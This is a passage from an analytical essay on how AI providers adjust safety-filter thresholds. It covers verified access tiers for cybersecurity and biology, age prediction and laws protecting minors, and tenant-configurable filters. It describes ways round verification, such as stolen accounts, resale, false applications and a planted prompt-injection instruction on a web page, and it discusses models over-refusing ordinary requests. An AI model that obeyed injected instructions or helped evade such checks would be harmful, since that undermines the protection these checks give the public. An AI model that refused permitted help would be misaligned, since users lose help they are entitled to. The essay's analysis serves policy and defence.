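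Equalised odds also requires a provider to compare miss rates, which are hard to measure. To estimate a false-halt rate, reviewers only have to read the requests the filter stopped, because nearly all the others are harmless. If the filter halts 200 of 10,000 requests and reviewers find that 40 of those halts were false, the false-halt rate is about 0.41% whether the filter missed no harmful requests or 100, but the miss rate is zero in the first case and about 38% in the second.

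## Loosening the threshold for verified customers

A job on a bank's security team is evidence of why someone wants attack code, but only if the provider can confirm it. Anyone can type "I am an authorised tester" into a chat window, so verified access relies on documents such as a passport or a company registration.

### What a check adds to the text

A filter that reads only the text of a request often cannot distinguish a defender from an intruder. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, which announced a pilot program in February 2026, gives this as a reason for verifying users and uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example.

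Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests for working attack code, and 200 of them are harmful. If it treats a missed harm as 99 times as bad as a false halt, its threshold is a 1% chance of harm, so it should halt them all. Now suppose it starts checking credentials, and the people who pass send half of the honest requests but only 1% of the harmful ones.

| | Requests | Harmful | Chance of harm | At a 1% threshold |
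|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Everyone, before the check | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | Halt |
| Verified | 4,902 | 2 | 0.04% | Answer |
| Not verified | 5,098 | 198 | 3.9% | Halt |

Verified access can be compatible with a uniform standard of risk. The provider tolerates the same probability of harm for every customer, and verified customers get answers because the provider knows more about them.

The check must be stricter when a missed harm could do more damage. If a missed harm is as bad as 9,999 false halts, the halt threshold is 0.01%, so a 0.04% chance of harm is too high. To meet that threshold, the check could let through only about one harmful request in 400, compared with one in 100 in the example. This is the main argument for several tiers, with more proof required for more dangerous work.

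Honest people who don't verify can end up worse off. With a threshold of 3%, the provider would have answered everyone before the check, because the chance of harm was 2%. After the check, so many honest people have left the unverified group that its chance of harm rises to 3.9%, and the provider would halt it. Granting exceptions to verified customers can therefore give a provider a reason to tighten the filter for everyone else.

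### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic ran two access programs from spring 2026. Project Glasswing made Claude Mythos, the company's strongest family of models for cybersecurity, available to organisations that secure critical software. The original Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the company combined the two programs in October.

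The rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that describes three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
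| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the newest Mythos model but differ in the kinds of work the filter permits, so moving up a tier is more like changing the filter's policy than its threshold. Red Team Access covers the work that Anthropic had classed as high-risk dual use and had said it would block until it could limit access to known good actors.

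Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request that states a malicious intent, but attackers can avoid this rule by not stating theirs. The program applies only to cybersecurity, so a bank's approved testers face the same biology filter as before.

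Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work.

To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must prove that the company runs a serious security program, either with a current security certificate or with a paid bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The company must also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's skill through certifications, published work or a redacted report. An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof can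 still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent report, contract or client reference.

Anthropic wants evidence that it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes sense under Bayes' rule, because a document is stronger evidence the harder it is for an attacker to produce, and anyone can write a LinkedIn profile.

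Applicants must also protect their access once they have it. Defense Access requires multi-factor login. It also requires customers to replace their API keys, which let software connect without a person logging in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will also require a phishing-resistant login method, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

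Organisations attest to these controls themselves. Anthropic's software enforces a few of them by keeping a workspace inactive if it has the wrong key settings, but no setting can confirm that a background check took place.

### Colleagues, clients and stored data

Approval rests on evidence about a particular team, so it becomes less reliable as other people use the access. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator can limit Defense Access to a role, such as the security team. On the smaller Team plan, it applies to every user, so someone who steals an accountant's login also gets the access approved for the security team.

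In the two upper tiers, administrators count towards the user limit, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in every workspace until it removes someone. New users must belong to the team named in the application.

The restrictions on serving clients have the same purpose. Approval covers an organisation's own systems and independent bug-bounty research. A firm that wants to use Claude on a client's behalf needs separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet approve products that let customers write prompts, because unverified people would again be directing the model.

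Members of the program must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff may review what automated systems flag. Organisations exempt from data retention can use the program internally without Anthropic keeping their data. The exemption helps banks and hospitals with strict confidentiality rules, but it removes the stored record that an investigator would need.

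### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's February pilot began with the model GPT-5.3-Codex and $10 million in credits for defensive work. The company now offers Daybreak, which has two levels of access. It intends Blue for everyday defence, such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red for advanced, authorised attack tests. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is for organisations, with a few exceptions.

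| Models | Under Blue | Under Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier models | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals after a separate approval |

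A defender with only Blue has to choose between the newest model and the looser filter. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a higher C_miss for the more capable model would justify this restriction. Evidence strong enough to loosen the filter for GPT-6 Sol may then be too weak to loosen it for GPT-6.2 Sol.

Anthropic did the opposite, giving even its lowest tier the strongest model and restricting the kinds of work allowed. This is better for someone responding to a live attack, who needs the best help available. But it relies more on the filter, because an analyst's questions about malware can resemble those of someone writing it. If the filter misclassifies a malware writer's questions as an analyst's, a dishonest member of Anthropic's lowest tier gets more capable help than a dishonest Blue user would.

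After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. Even then, reduced refusals are off by default, and the user or the software has to turn them on for a request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the switch is in the model menu.

The extra step helps when an approved engineer asks an agent to summarise web pages and one page contains hidden instructions to attack a server. If the engineer left the switch off, the standard filter still applies. The switch does much less against a thief who has taken over the engineer's account, since the thief can turn it on. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI adds a list of approved network addresses, so a stolen key shouldn't work from the thief's own computer.

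Besides identity and intended use, OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which concerns the benefit of access more than its risk. In the cost rule, this criterion belongs in C_false, because wrongly halting someone who maintains software used by millions does more damage than wrongly halting a hobbyist. It is a legitimate reason for a looser threshold, but it favours applicants whose work is more important over others who are just as honest.

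### Biology behind a vetted door

Honest and harmful requests overlap in biology too. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an approach that goes further than Daybreak. The model is a version of GPT-5.5 with more training in the life sciences, and OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI calls vetted access the primary safeguard and, unlike with its widely available models, runs no automated monitor that blocks answers in real time. Once a customer is admitted, then, no halt threshold applies to most biology questions.

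The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI checks for misuse afterward. Customers must show that they do legitimate research with a public benefit, give access only to people who need it, and guard against misuse by their own staff.

Whether loosening the threshold for verified customers is reasonable depends partly on how much more capable the model is. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved 53.3% of problems on a test based on unpublished lab procedures, against 44.1% for GPT-5.5. It did slightly worse on a virology test, at 51.2% against 53.7%, though OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology. OpenAI places both models at its "High" level of biological risk, below "Critical". The additional danger therefore seems to come mostly from the model refusing fewer requests.

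Reviewing conversations afterwards is also safer in biology than in cybersecurity, because growing and releasing a pathogen usually takes far longer than running an exploit. OpenAI might have weeks to notice a suspicious project and alert someone, although revoking the customer's access would not remove the information they had already received.

For customers who want the mainline models instead, the contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* puts more of the responsibility on the applicant. The research must fit the institution's mission. The customer must name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Giving false information is a serious breach of contract, and all customers except some governments must cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if someone misuses their credentials.

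That last term gives a customer a financial reason to supervise its staff, whom it can watch more easily than OpenAI can. But a small biotech company could not pay for the damage from an epidemic, so the term works best for moderate harms and large customers.

Anthropic keeps more of the filter in place. Under its Life Sciences Verification Program, vetted researchers use Claude Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards stay on. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more.

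Researchers outside the program may be missing a lot. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and had two outside organisations test the designs. Across twelve targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model, but it redirects professional biology questions to the weaker Opus models. This result strengthens the case for finding a way to give these researchers access.

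### Stolen accounts, resale and false applications

A stolen account can quickly undo the benefit of verification. In the earlier example, verified customers sent 4,902 requests, of which 2 were harmful. If someone steals one account and sends 100 harmful requests, the share of harmful requests in that group rises from 0.04% to about 2%, the same as before the provider verified anyone.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts to misuse AI models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. In Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, Justin Beals, founder of the security firm Strike Graph, warns that organisations given powerful cyber models could become targets themselves. Short-lived keys limit how long stolen credentials are useful. To detect the theft, the provider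 must watch for changes in an account's behaviour, which requires stored data.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to reconcile that need with confidentiality. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of misuse or stolen credentials, then send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic developed the safeguards with more than 100 customers and is introducing them in phases.

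Customer-only review should work well when the customer is the victim of a theft. A bank, for example, wants to find the intruder and knows which employees were on holiday. It works much less well when the customer is the culprit, because a front company that obtained access dishonestly would receive the warnings about its own conduct. The provider could reduce this risk by reserving customer-only review for organisations it has independent reasons to trust, or by requiring a second reviewer for the most serious warnings.

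Resale is harder to detect than theft because the account's owner cooperates. OpenAI prohibits reselling Daybreak or passing requests through it for others, and Anthropic can remove a member that serves clients without approval. But a tester who honestly passes every check can still sell access later. Anthropic reports that companies copying its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make each such account more expensive, and user limits restrict how many people can openly share one.

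False applications are most worrying in biology, where the most capable attackers may be governments. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. A state can register a laboratory, hire real scientists and let them publish real research for years, so its paperwork could be better than a small university's. Verification filters out impulsive and poorly funded attackers far more effectively than states, so a provider still needs to limit what even a verified biologist can obtain.

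### The figures that would settle it

The best published number on the benefits comes from Glasswing. According to Claims Journal, its partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger because it surveyed only some partners.

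These numbers are large, but they don't isolate the effect of looser filters. Partners would have found some of the flaws with an ordinary model, and finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it.

Almost no information is available about the drawbacks of these programs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many applications it approves or rejects, how long applicants actually wait, how often honest members are still halted, or how many approved accounts turn out to be abusive. Anthropic gives target review times but acknowledges that Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. Both companies warn that approved users will still get some refusals, but neither gives a rate.

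Even a published count would include only the abuse that somebody noticed. A provider could measure the strength of its check more directly by hiring people to submit false applications. If 300 attempts all failed, the provider could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts succeed. To support the earlier example's stricter limit of one in 400, it would need about 1,200 failures in a row. Those figures would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the testers, but they would be more informative than a list of required documents.

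### The provider as judge

Anthropic may, at its sole discretion, review, narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may suspend biology access on similar terms, without a refund. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's program can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

A formal hearing before each suspension would give an attacker time to finish, so a provider is justified in suspending an account first and hearing the customer afterwards. This does not justify leaving the final decision to the provider alone, because it has commercial interests and the applicant may be a competitor or a researcher who has criticised its products. An outside reviewer could examine a sample of rejections without slowing urgent suspensions.

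The rules also favour large organisations. A company with a security certificate, a legal department and a year-old bug bounty already has most of the evidence needed for Red Team access. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not the tier that permits writing exploits, however good their record. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with OpenAI service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause high friction for other researchers.

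Anthropic's alternative route for small testing firms reduces the problem, and its Defense tier is open to people on an ordinary paid plan. Some advantage for large organisations is hard to avoid, because they have more to lose if they misbehave and leave more records to check. But size is only a rough guide to honesty. For a wider range of work, a provider could accept other evidence, such as an independent researcher's long history of reporting flaws responsibly.

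Access also depends on a customer's location. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access. Anthropic still reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid at that level depends partly on the US government's decision. Government agencies may know things about an applicant that a company could never discover, but they may also turn applicants away for diplomatic reasons unrelated to the risk of misuse.

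### Three weeks of export controls

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, export controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so the company would have had to distinguish them from Americans in the same workplace. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

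Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy and concerns about Chinese access to Mythos had alarmed the administration. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), critics including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers.

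Part of their case was that other models could do the same things. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. This is a good argument that the restrictions prevented little harm from the reported technique. It does not by itself show that defenders lost much, because they could use those other models too. Defenders lost the capabilities that only the new models had, and the loss was probably greatest for Mythos 5 users, who had faced fewer safeguards.

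The government first restored access to organisations it could approve by name. On 26 June it cleared a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, but objected to making this process the long-term default. A short list of approved customers is quick to check and hard to cheat, but it excludes nearly all honest users.

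Anthropic's current checks would not fully solve the problem if the same order came again. An individual applicant shows a government ID, but a driving licence usually doesn't prove citizenship. An organisation verifies itself and the person applying, but this doesn't establish the nationality of its 75 testers. Most people who use the public models never go through the program. Anthropic would probably have to choose again between suspending everyone and asking millions of people for their passports.

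Those passports would also be weak evidence of intent. Even if foreign nationals were twice as likely as Americans to misuse a model, learning that someone was foreign would at most double the odds of harm, while the professional credentials in the earlier example cut those odds by a factor of 50. The government may have been more concerned with keeping a strategic technology from rival states than with individual misuse. Nationality is more relevant to that aim, although a passport doesn't show who its holder works for.

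## Tightening the threshold for vulnerable users

A professional tester who wants a looser threshold has good reason to provide supporting documents. People who would be safer with a stricter threshold rarely have a reason to say so, and some don't know they would be safer. A provider that wants to protect them has to guess or rely on what they happen to mention.

### The same answer for two people

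*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of the sleeping pill zolpidem would be dangerous. The answer helps most people who ask, because they are careful or curious, but someone with depression might use it to plan an overdose. The paper's medical example is an order for beer, placed through an AI agent that shops online. The order is routine for most customers, but if the customer is pregnant, drinking the beer could harm the fetus.

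The cost rule covers both cases if "harmful" means that the answer would lead to harm, whatever the person intends. Depression raises *p*, the probability of harm. Suppose 0.1% of people who ask about zolpidem would use the answer to hurt themselves, but 5% of those who have just told the chatbot they are thinking about suicide would do so. With a threshold of 1%, the filter should allow the answer for the ordinary user and stop it for the person in crisis.

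Pregnancy mainly raises C_miss. The customer may be buying the beer for guests, but if she drinks it herself, it does more harm. If a missed harm becomes as bad as 999 false halts instead of 99, the halt threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%.

### What U-SafeBench found

U-SafeBench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, tests whether models take such facts into account. It pairs 157 user profiles, each a medical condition or a criminal record, with 1,507 instructions that are safe for most people but risky for someone with the matching profile.

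The researchers built the pairs in three ways. First, human annotators read prompts from an older safety dataset and named the kind of user for whom an answer would be dangerous, and the researchers kept a pair only if GPT-4o agreed. Second, GPT-4o wrote new questions for each profile, and people checked them. Third, the researchers looked up products that people with a given condition must avoid and wrote orders for those products. For comparison, they also paired 429 instructions with a harmless profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record.

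The safety score is the share of risky pairs that a model refuses, and the helpfulness score is the share of harmless pairs that it answers. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was a refusal and agreed with human judges on 92 of 100 sampled cases.

In and colleagues tested fifteen general models and three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter. The models averaged 18.6% on safety and 81.6% on helpfulness. Subtracting helpfulness from 100 gives a refusal rate of 18.4% for harmless profiles.

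| | Refused, risky profile | Refused, harmless profile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, two-step prompt | 48.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two-step prompt | 83.5% | 25.4% |

On average, the models refused at-risk users hardly more often than healthy ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets of instructions differ in size and may differ in their mix, but the profiles seem to have had almost no effect on Llama Guard 3. The models did worst on physical health, where they refused 10.3% of risky requests, compared with 16.7% for mental health and 42.7% for crime. They refused only 9.9% of risky orders to a shopping agent, compared with 43.1% of risky questions.

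The researchers' remedy is a two-step prompt that first asks the model to list what it should avoid with this particular user, then asks it to answer using that list. Across the fifteen general models, average safety rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, while helpfulness fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. A few models accounted for most of the improvement, and four of the fifteen became less safe. An instruction never to refuse had a larger effect in the opposite direction, cutting average safety to 8.9%.

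All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting problem is that every risky request in the test comes from someone with an illness or a conviction, and every harmless one from someone with neither. A model that refused everything from anyone who mentioned depression, even a request for a soup recipe, could score 100% on both measures. The test would need ordinary questions from vulnerable people to catch this.

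Later benchmarks cover more situations. *PSG-Agent* (2025) varies the user's profile across eight areas, including money, careers and education, and proposes a filter that takes the profile into account. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests agents that remember earlier conversations and finds that personal details can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate, even when those conversations were innocent. A provider should therefore let unconfirmed personal facts tighten a threshold but not loosen it, and reserve looser thresholds for verified access.

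### How ChatGPT decides who is a minor

Providers and lawmakers have done more about age than about any other vulnerability. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether each consumer account belongs to someone under 18. The system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how its use changes over time. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may also use the general topics a person discusses. When the company isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the safer settings.

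Since 18 August, those settings have formed a separate version of the chatbot, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). People who give their age as 13 to 17 and anyone the system estimates to be under 18 are placed in it automatically. It reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it should not call itself a friend and that it gives more frequent reminders to take a break. Minors see no adverts. Parents who link their accounts can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and may get an alert if their child seems to be in serious danger.

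Tightening the threshold for vulnerable users mostly means changing the policy on what is allowed rather than the filter's cutoff. A violent story that would be acceptable for an adult becomes something to avoid for a minor, regardless of how confident the filter is about the story's content. The most important cutoff is the one applied to the estimate of the user's age.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system placed some adults in teen mode. They can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images, and then stops predicting the person's age.

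In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would always have a fast way to restore full access. But according to its current help page, adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version. Others have to check whether their settings offer the option, because availability varies by account.

### Adults restricted for each minor protected

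The best public figure on accuracy is second-hand and comes from Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI keeps adjusting the system, so the rate may have changed. The share of adults classed as minors does not appear to be public.

An example with a million accounts illustrates why both rates matter. It assumes that the system catches 88% of minors and wrongly restricts 5% of adults (an invented figure).

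| Share of accounts held by minors | Minors protected | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults restricted per minor protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 176,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 88,000 | 12,000 | 45,000 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 17,600 | 2,400 | 49,000 | 2.8 |

Minors who give their real age get the teen settings anyway, so age prediction makes a difference only for those who claim to be adults. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, and four fifths of those minors give their real age. Prediction catches 17,600 of the 20,000 who don't and restricts 45,000 adults, or about 2.6 adults for each extra minor protected. Including the minors who gave their real age would lower the ratio to about one adult for every two minors. The real ratio could be worse than 2.6, because teenagers who lie about their age may also be harder to detect.

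As the system gets stricter, it restricts more and more adults for each additional minor it protects. Suppose OpenAI could catch 95% of those 20,000 minors by accepting a 10% error rate for adults. That would protect 1,400 more minors and restrict 45,000 more adults, or about 32 adults for each additional minor.

Whether that is too many depends on how much the restriction harms adults and how much minors would be harmed without it. Most adults lose little, since they can still work, study and ask questions. A novelist who writes violent scenes loses much more. Adults can appeal to end the restriction, but having to hand over a selfie or a passport is also a burden.

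"Protected" also overstates what minors get. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), published in October, reports on tests by the child-safety group Common Sense Media, whose institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen mode launched. In one test, a tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, discussed self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Longer conversations on other accounts, up to an hour, also triggered none. Some of the other safeguards worked. The conversations were staged, and OpenAI promises alerts only in limited high-risk situations, but a 13-year-old who talks about self-harm for that long would seem to qualify. The tester did not need to fool the age check, so a better one would not have helped.

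### What the law requires

California has gone further than most states. On 10 September 2026, its governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* attributes his death to coaching by ChatGPT. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines by what a system can do, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots.

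From 2027, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the age will mostly come from the phone's operating system, which will ask for it at account setup and share an age bracket. For websites, operators will have to follow rules that the state's attorney general has proposed but not finalized. The draft rules allow face-based age estimates, ID and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether a person is a minor, but they don't let operators rely on the age a user states.

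Most of the other duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes, a child's account must start with push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations turned off. It must also limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or trying to diagnose or treat the child.

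New York's governor signed a law in October that takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law bans twelve broad kinds of unsafe feature for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Providers must offer several ways to check age, at least one of which doesn't need a government ID, and must delete the age data afterwards. Colorado also requires age estimation, and Eichen and Leong think largely the same techniques will satisfy its rules and California's.

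The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would take a stricter approach by banning everyone under 18 from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it on 30 April, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

### Private facts and false ones

Treating vulnerable people differently requires collecting or inferring information that they may prefer to keep private. Proton, which sells privacy products and so has an interest in the matter, calls age prediction "AI surveillance" because it classifies people by what they discuss and when. Some adults who are misclassified as minors lose more privacy when they appeal, because they have to give an outside company a picture of their face.

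Age is less sensitive than other facts that the kind of filter envisaged in U-SafeBench would need to know, such as depression, pregnancy, addiction or a criminal conviction. The benchmark's creators, In and colleagues, assume that the user has supplied this profile, and suggest that a model could otherwise infer it from past chats. A provider that inferred profiles for millions of people would hold a list of those it suspected of being suicidal. The list would include many people whom the system had misjudged, and if it leaked, some of those on it could lose a job or a custody case.

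A new California law requires a chatbot's memory to be off by default for children, which would stop it from recalling last week's conversation about self-harm. But the law doesn't count information necessary for the child's safety as memory, so an operator can probably keep a warning without keeping the conversation for the chatbot to use. New York may be stricter, since its governor said that chatbots will no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health. A provider could reduce the risk by storing only an instruction to take extra care, without a diagnosis, and deleting it after a few weeks, though the instruction would still reveal something about the child to anyone else who could see it.

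People can also give false information. A 15-year-old can claim to be 30, and a parent and child may share one account. Health is even harder to confirm than age, and no provider could reasonably ask for proof that a customer is not depressed. Someone who learns that mentioning depression leads to refusals can open a new account and leave it out, or ask on behalf of a friend. If providers treat people more strictly after they disclose a problem, users will learn to stop disclosing, and the signal will become less reliable over time.

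### When caution withholds help

A person with depression who takes zolpidem every night may ask about dangerous doses because they can't remember whether they have already taken tonight's pill. A refusal leaves that person less safe, and that harm belongs in C_false. If vulnerability makes both errors ten times as bad, the threshold stays the same.

U-SafeBench cannot measure this loss because it counts only a refusal as safe. A better reply to the zolpidem question might explain what to do about a possible double dose, recommend calling a pharmacist or poison line, ask whether the person is safe, and leave out the lethal dose. That reply gives most of the benefit of an answer with much less of the danger, but the benchmark's judge could count it as a failure.

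The benchmark also treats advice and purchases alike. One of its risky requests is an order for margarita ingredients from someone with depression. A competent adult is entitled to make that choice, and many people would feel insulted if a shop refused. A short warning would inform the customer and leave the choice to them. Refusal is easier to defend when the user is a child, when the danger is immediate, or when someone else would be harmed.

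California's law states that it does not forbid giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. Without that exception, a cautious operator might block these subjects altogether, even for the children who most need advice. The ban on diagnosing or treating a child is more likely to cause trouble, because a filter may struggle to distinguish treatment from ordinary advice about, for example, a panic attack. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues more generally that age verification, content restrictions and bans repeat the mistakes of social media regulation, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls help only children whose parents use them, and a child at risk from a parent may need help that the parent does not control.

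### One stricter default for everyone

A provider could avoid most of the privacy problem by giving every user the stricter settings. It would not need to infer anyone's age or health, and users could not get a looser threshold by lying. A uniform rule would also protect vulnerable adults whom age-based settings do not cover. ChatGPT for Teens reduces content about extreme dieting for a healthy 17-year-old but not for a 19-year-old with anorexia.

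In the earlier example, age prediction left 2,400 minors who had claimed to be adults unprotected. A strict default would cover them too, but it would also restrict another 855,000 adults, or about 356 for each additional minor. It is worthwhile only if leaving one minor unprotected is at least as bad as restricting 356 adults.

The result of that test depends on the protection. Offering a crisis line easily passes, because an adult can ignore the offer in a few seconds. Lawmakers seem to agree, since MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* finds that all twelve state laws it covers require a crisis protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A two-hour daily limit would probably fail, because many adults use a chatbot throughout the working day. Limits on violent fiction are a closer call, and their value depends on evidence about harm to teenagers, which error rates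 don't measure.

California lets operators skip age checks if they apply the child protections to all users, but they must keep the time limits in place until they have actual knowledge that a person is an adult. Most adults who want a third hour of use would therefore still have to prove their age, which shows how hard it is to treat all users the same.

A provider can also let vulnerable adults choose stricter settings themselves, so it doesn't have to guess who needs them. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could ask the chatbot to avoid calorie counts without explaining why. A person in crisis might switch the protection off at the worst moment, but a day's delay before the looser settings return would give the crisis some time to pass.

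## Deciding what customers may change themselves

A tenant that changes a filter changes it for everyone who uses its product, whereas an adult who asks a chatbot to leave out calorie counts changes only their own conversations. A loose setting can also harm people who have never used the product. The large cloud providers still let tenants change many filters, but they differ on which ones and how far tenants can change them.

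### The settings at Azure, Google and Amazon

Azure's filters check for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and grade each prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high in severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default setting blocks content graded medium or high. Any customer can make a filter stricter, to block low-severity content too, or looser, to block only high-severity content. Turning a filter off, or having it label content without blocking it, requires Microsoft's approval.

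That approval is hard to get. Microsoft considers requests only from customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible program. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API* on Microsoft's support forum, describes a startup outside that group that handles sensitive material. The filter blocked one of the startup's prompts even at the loosest setting it could choose, and even after it removed everything that might be misread. In May 2026, Bell wrote that Microsoft had rejected the startup's application for looser filters, giving the reason as "Unmanaged" and adding that it was not accepting applications for managed status. This is one user's report, but Microsoft also tells readers in the guide to its older portal that they cannot currently become managed customers. The same sentence appears in Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, from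 about 2024.

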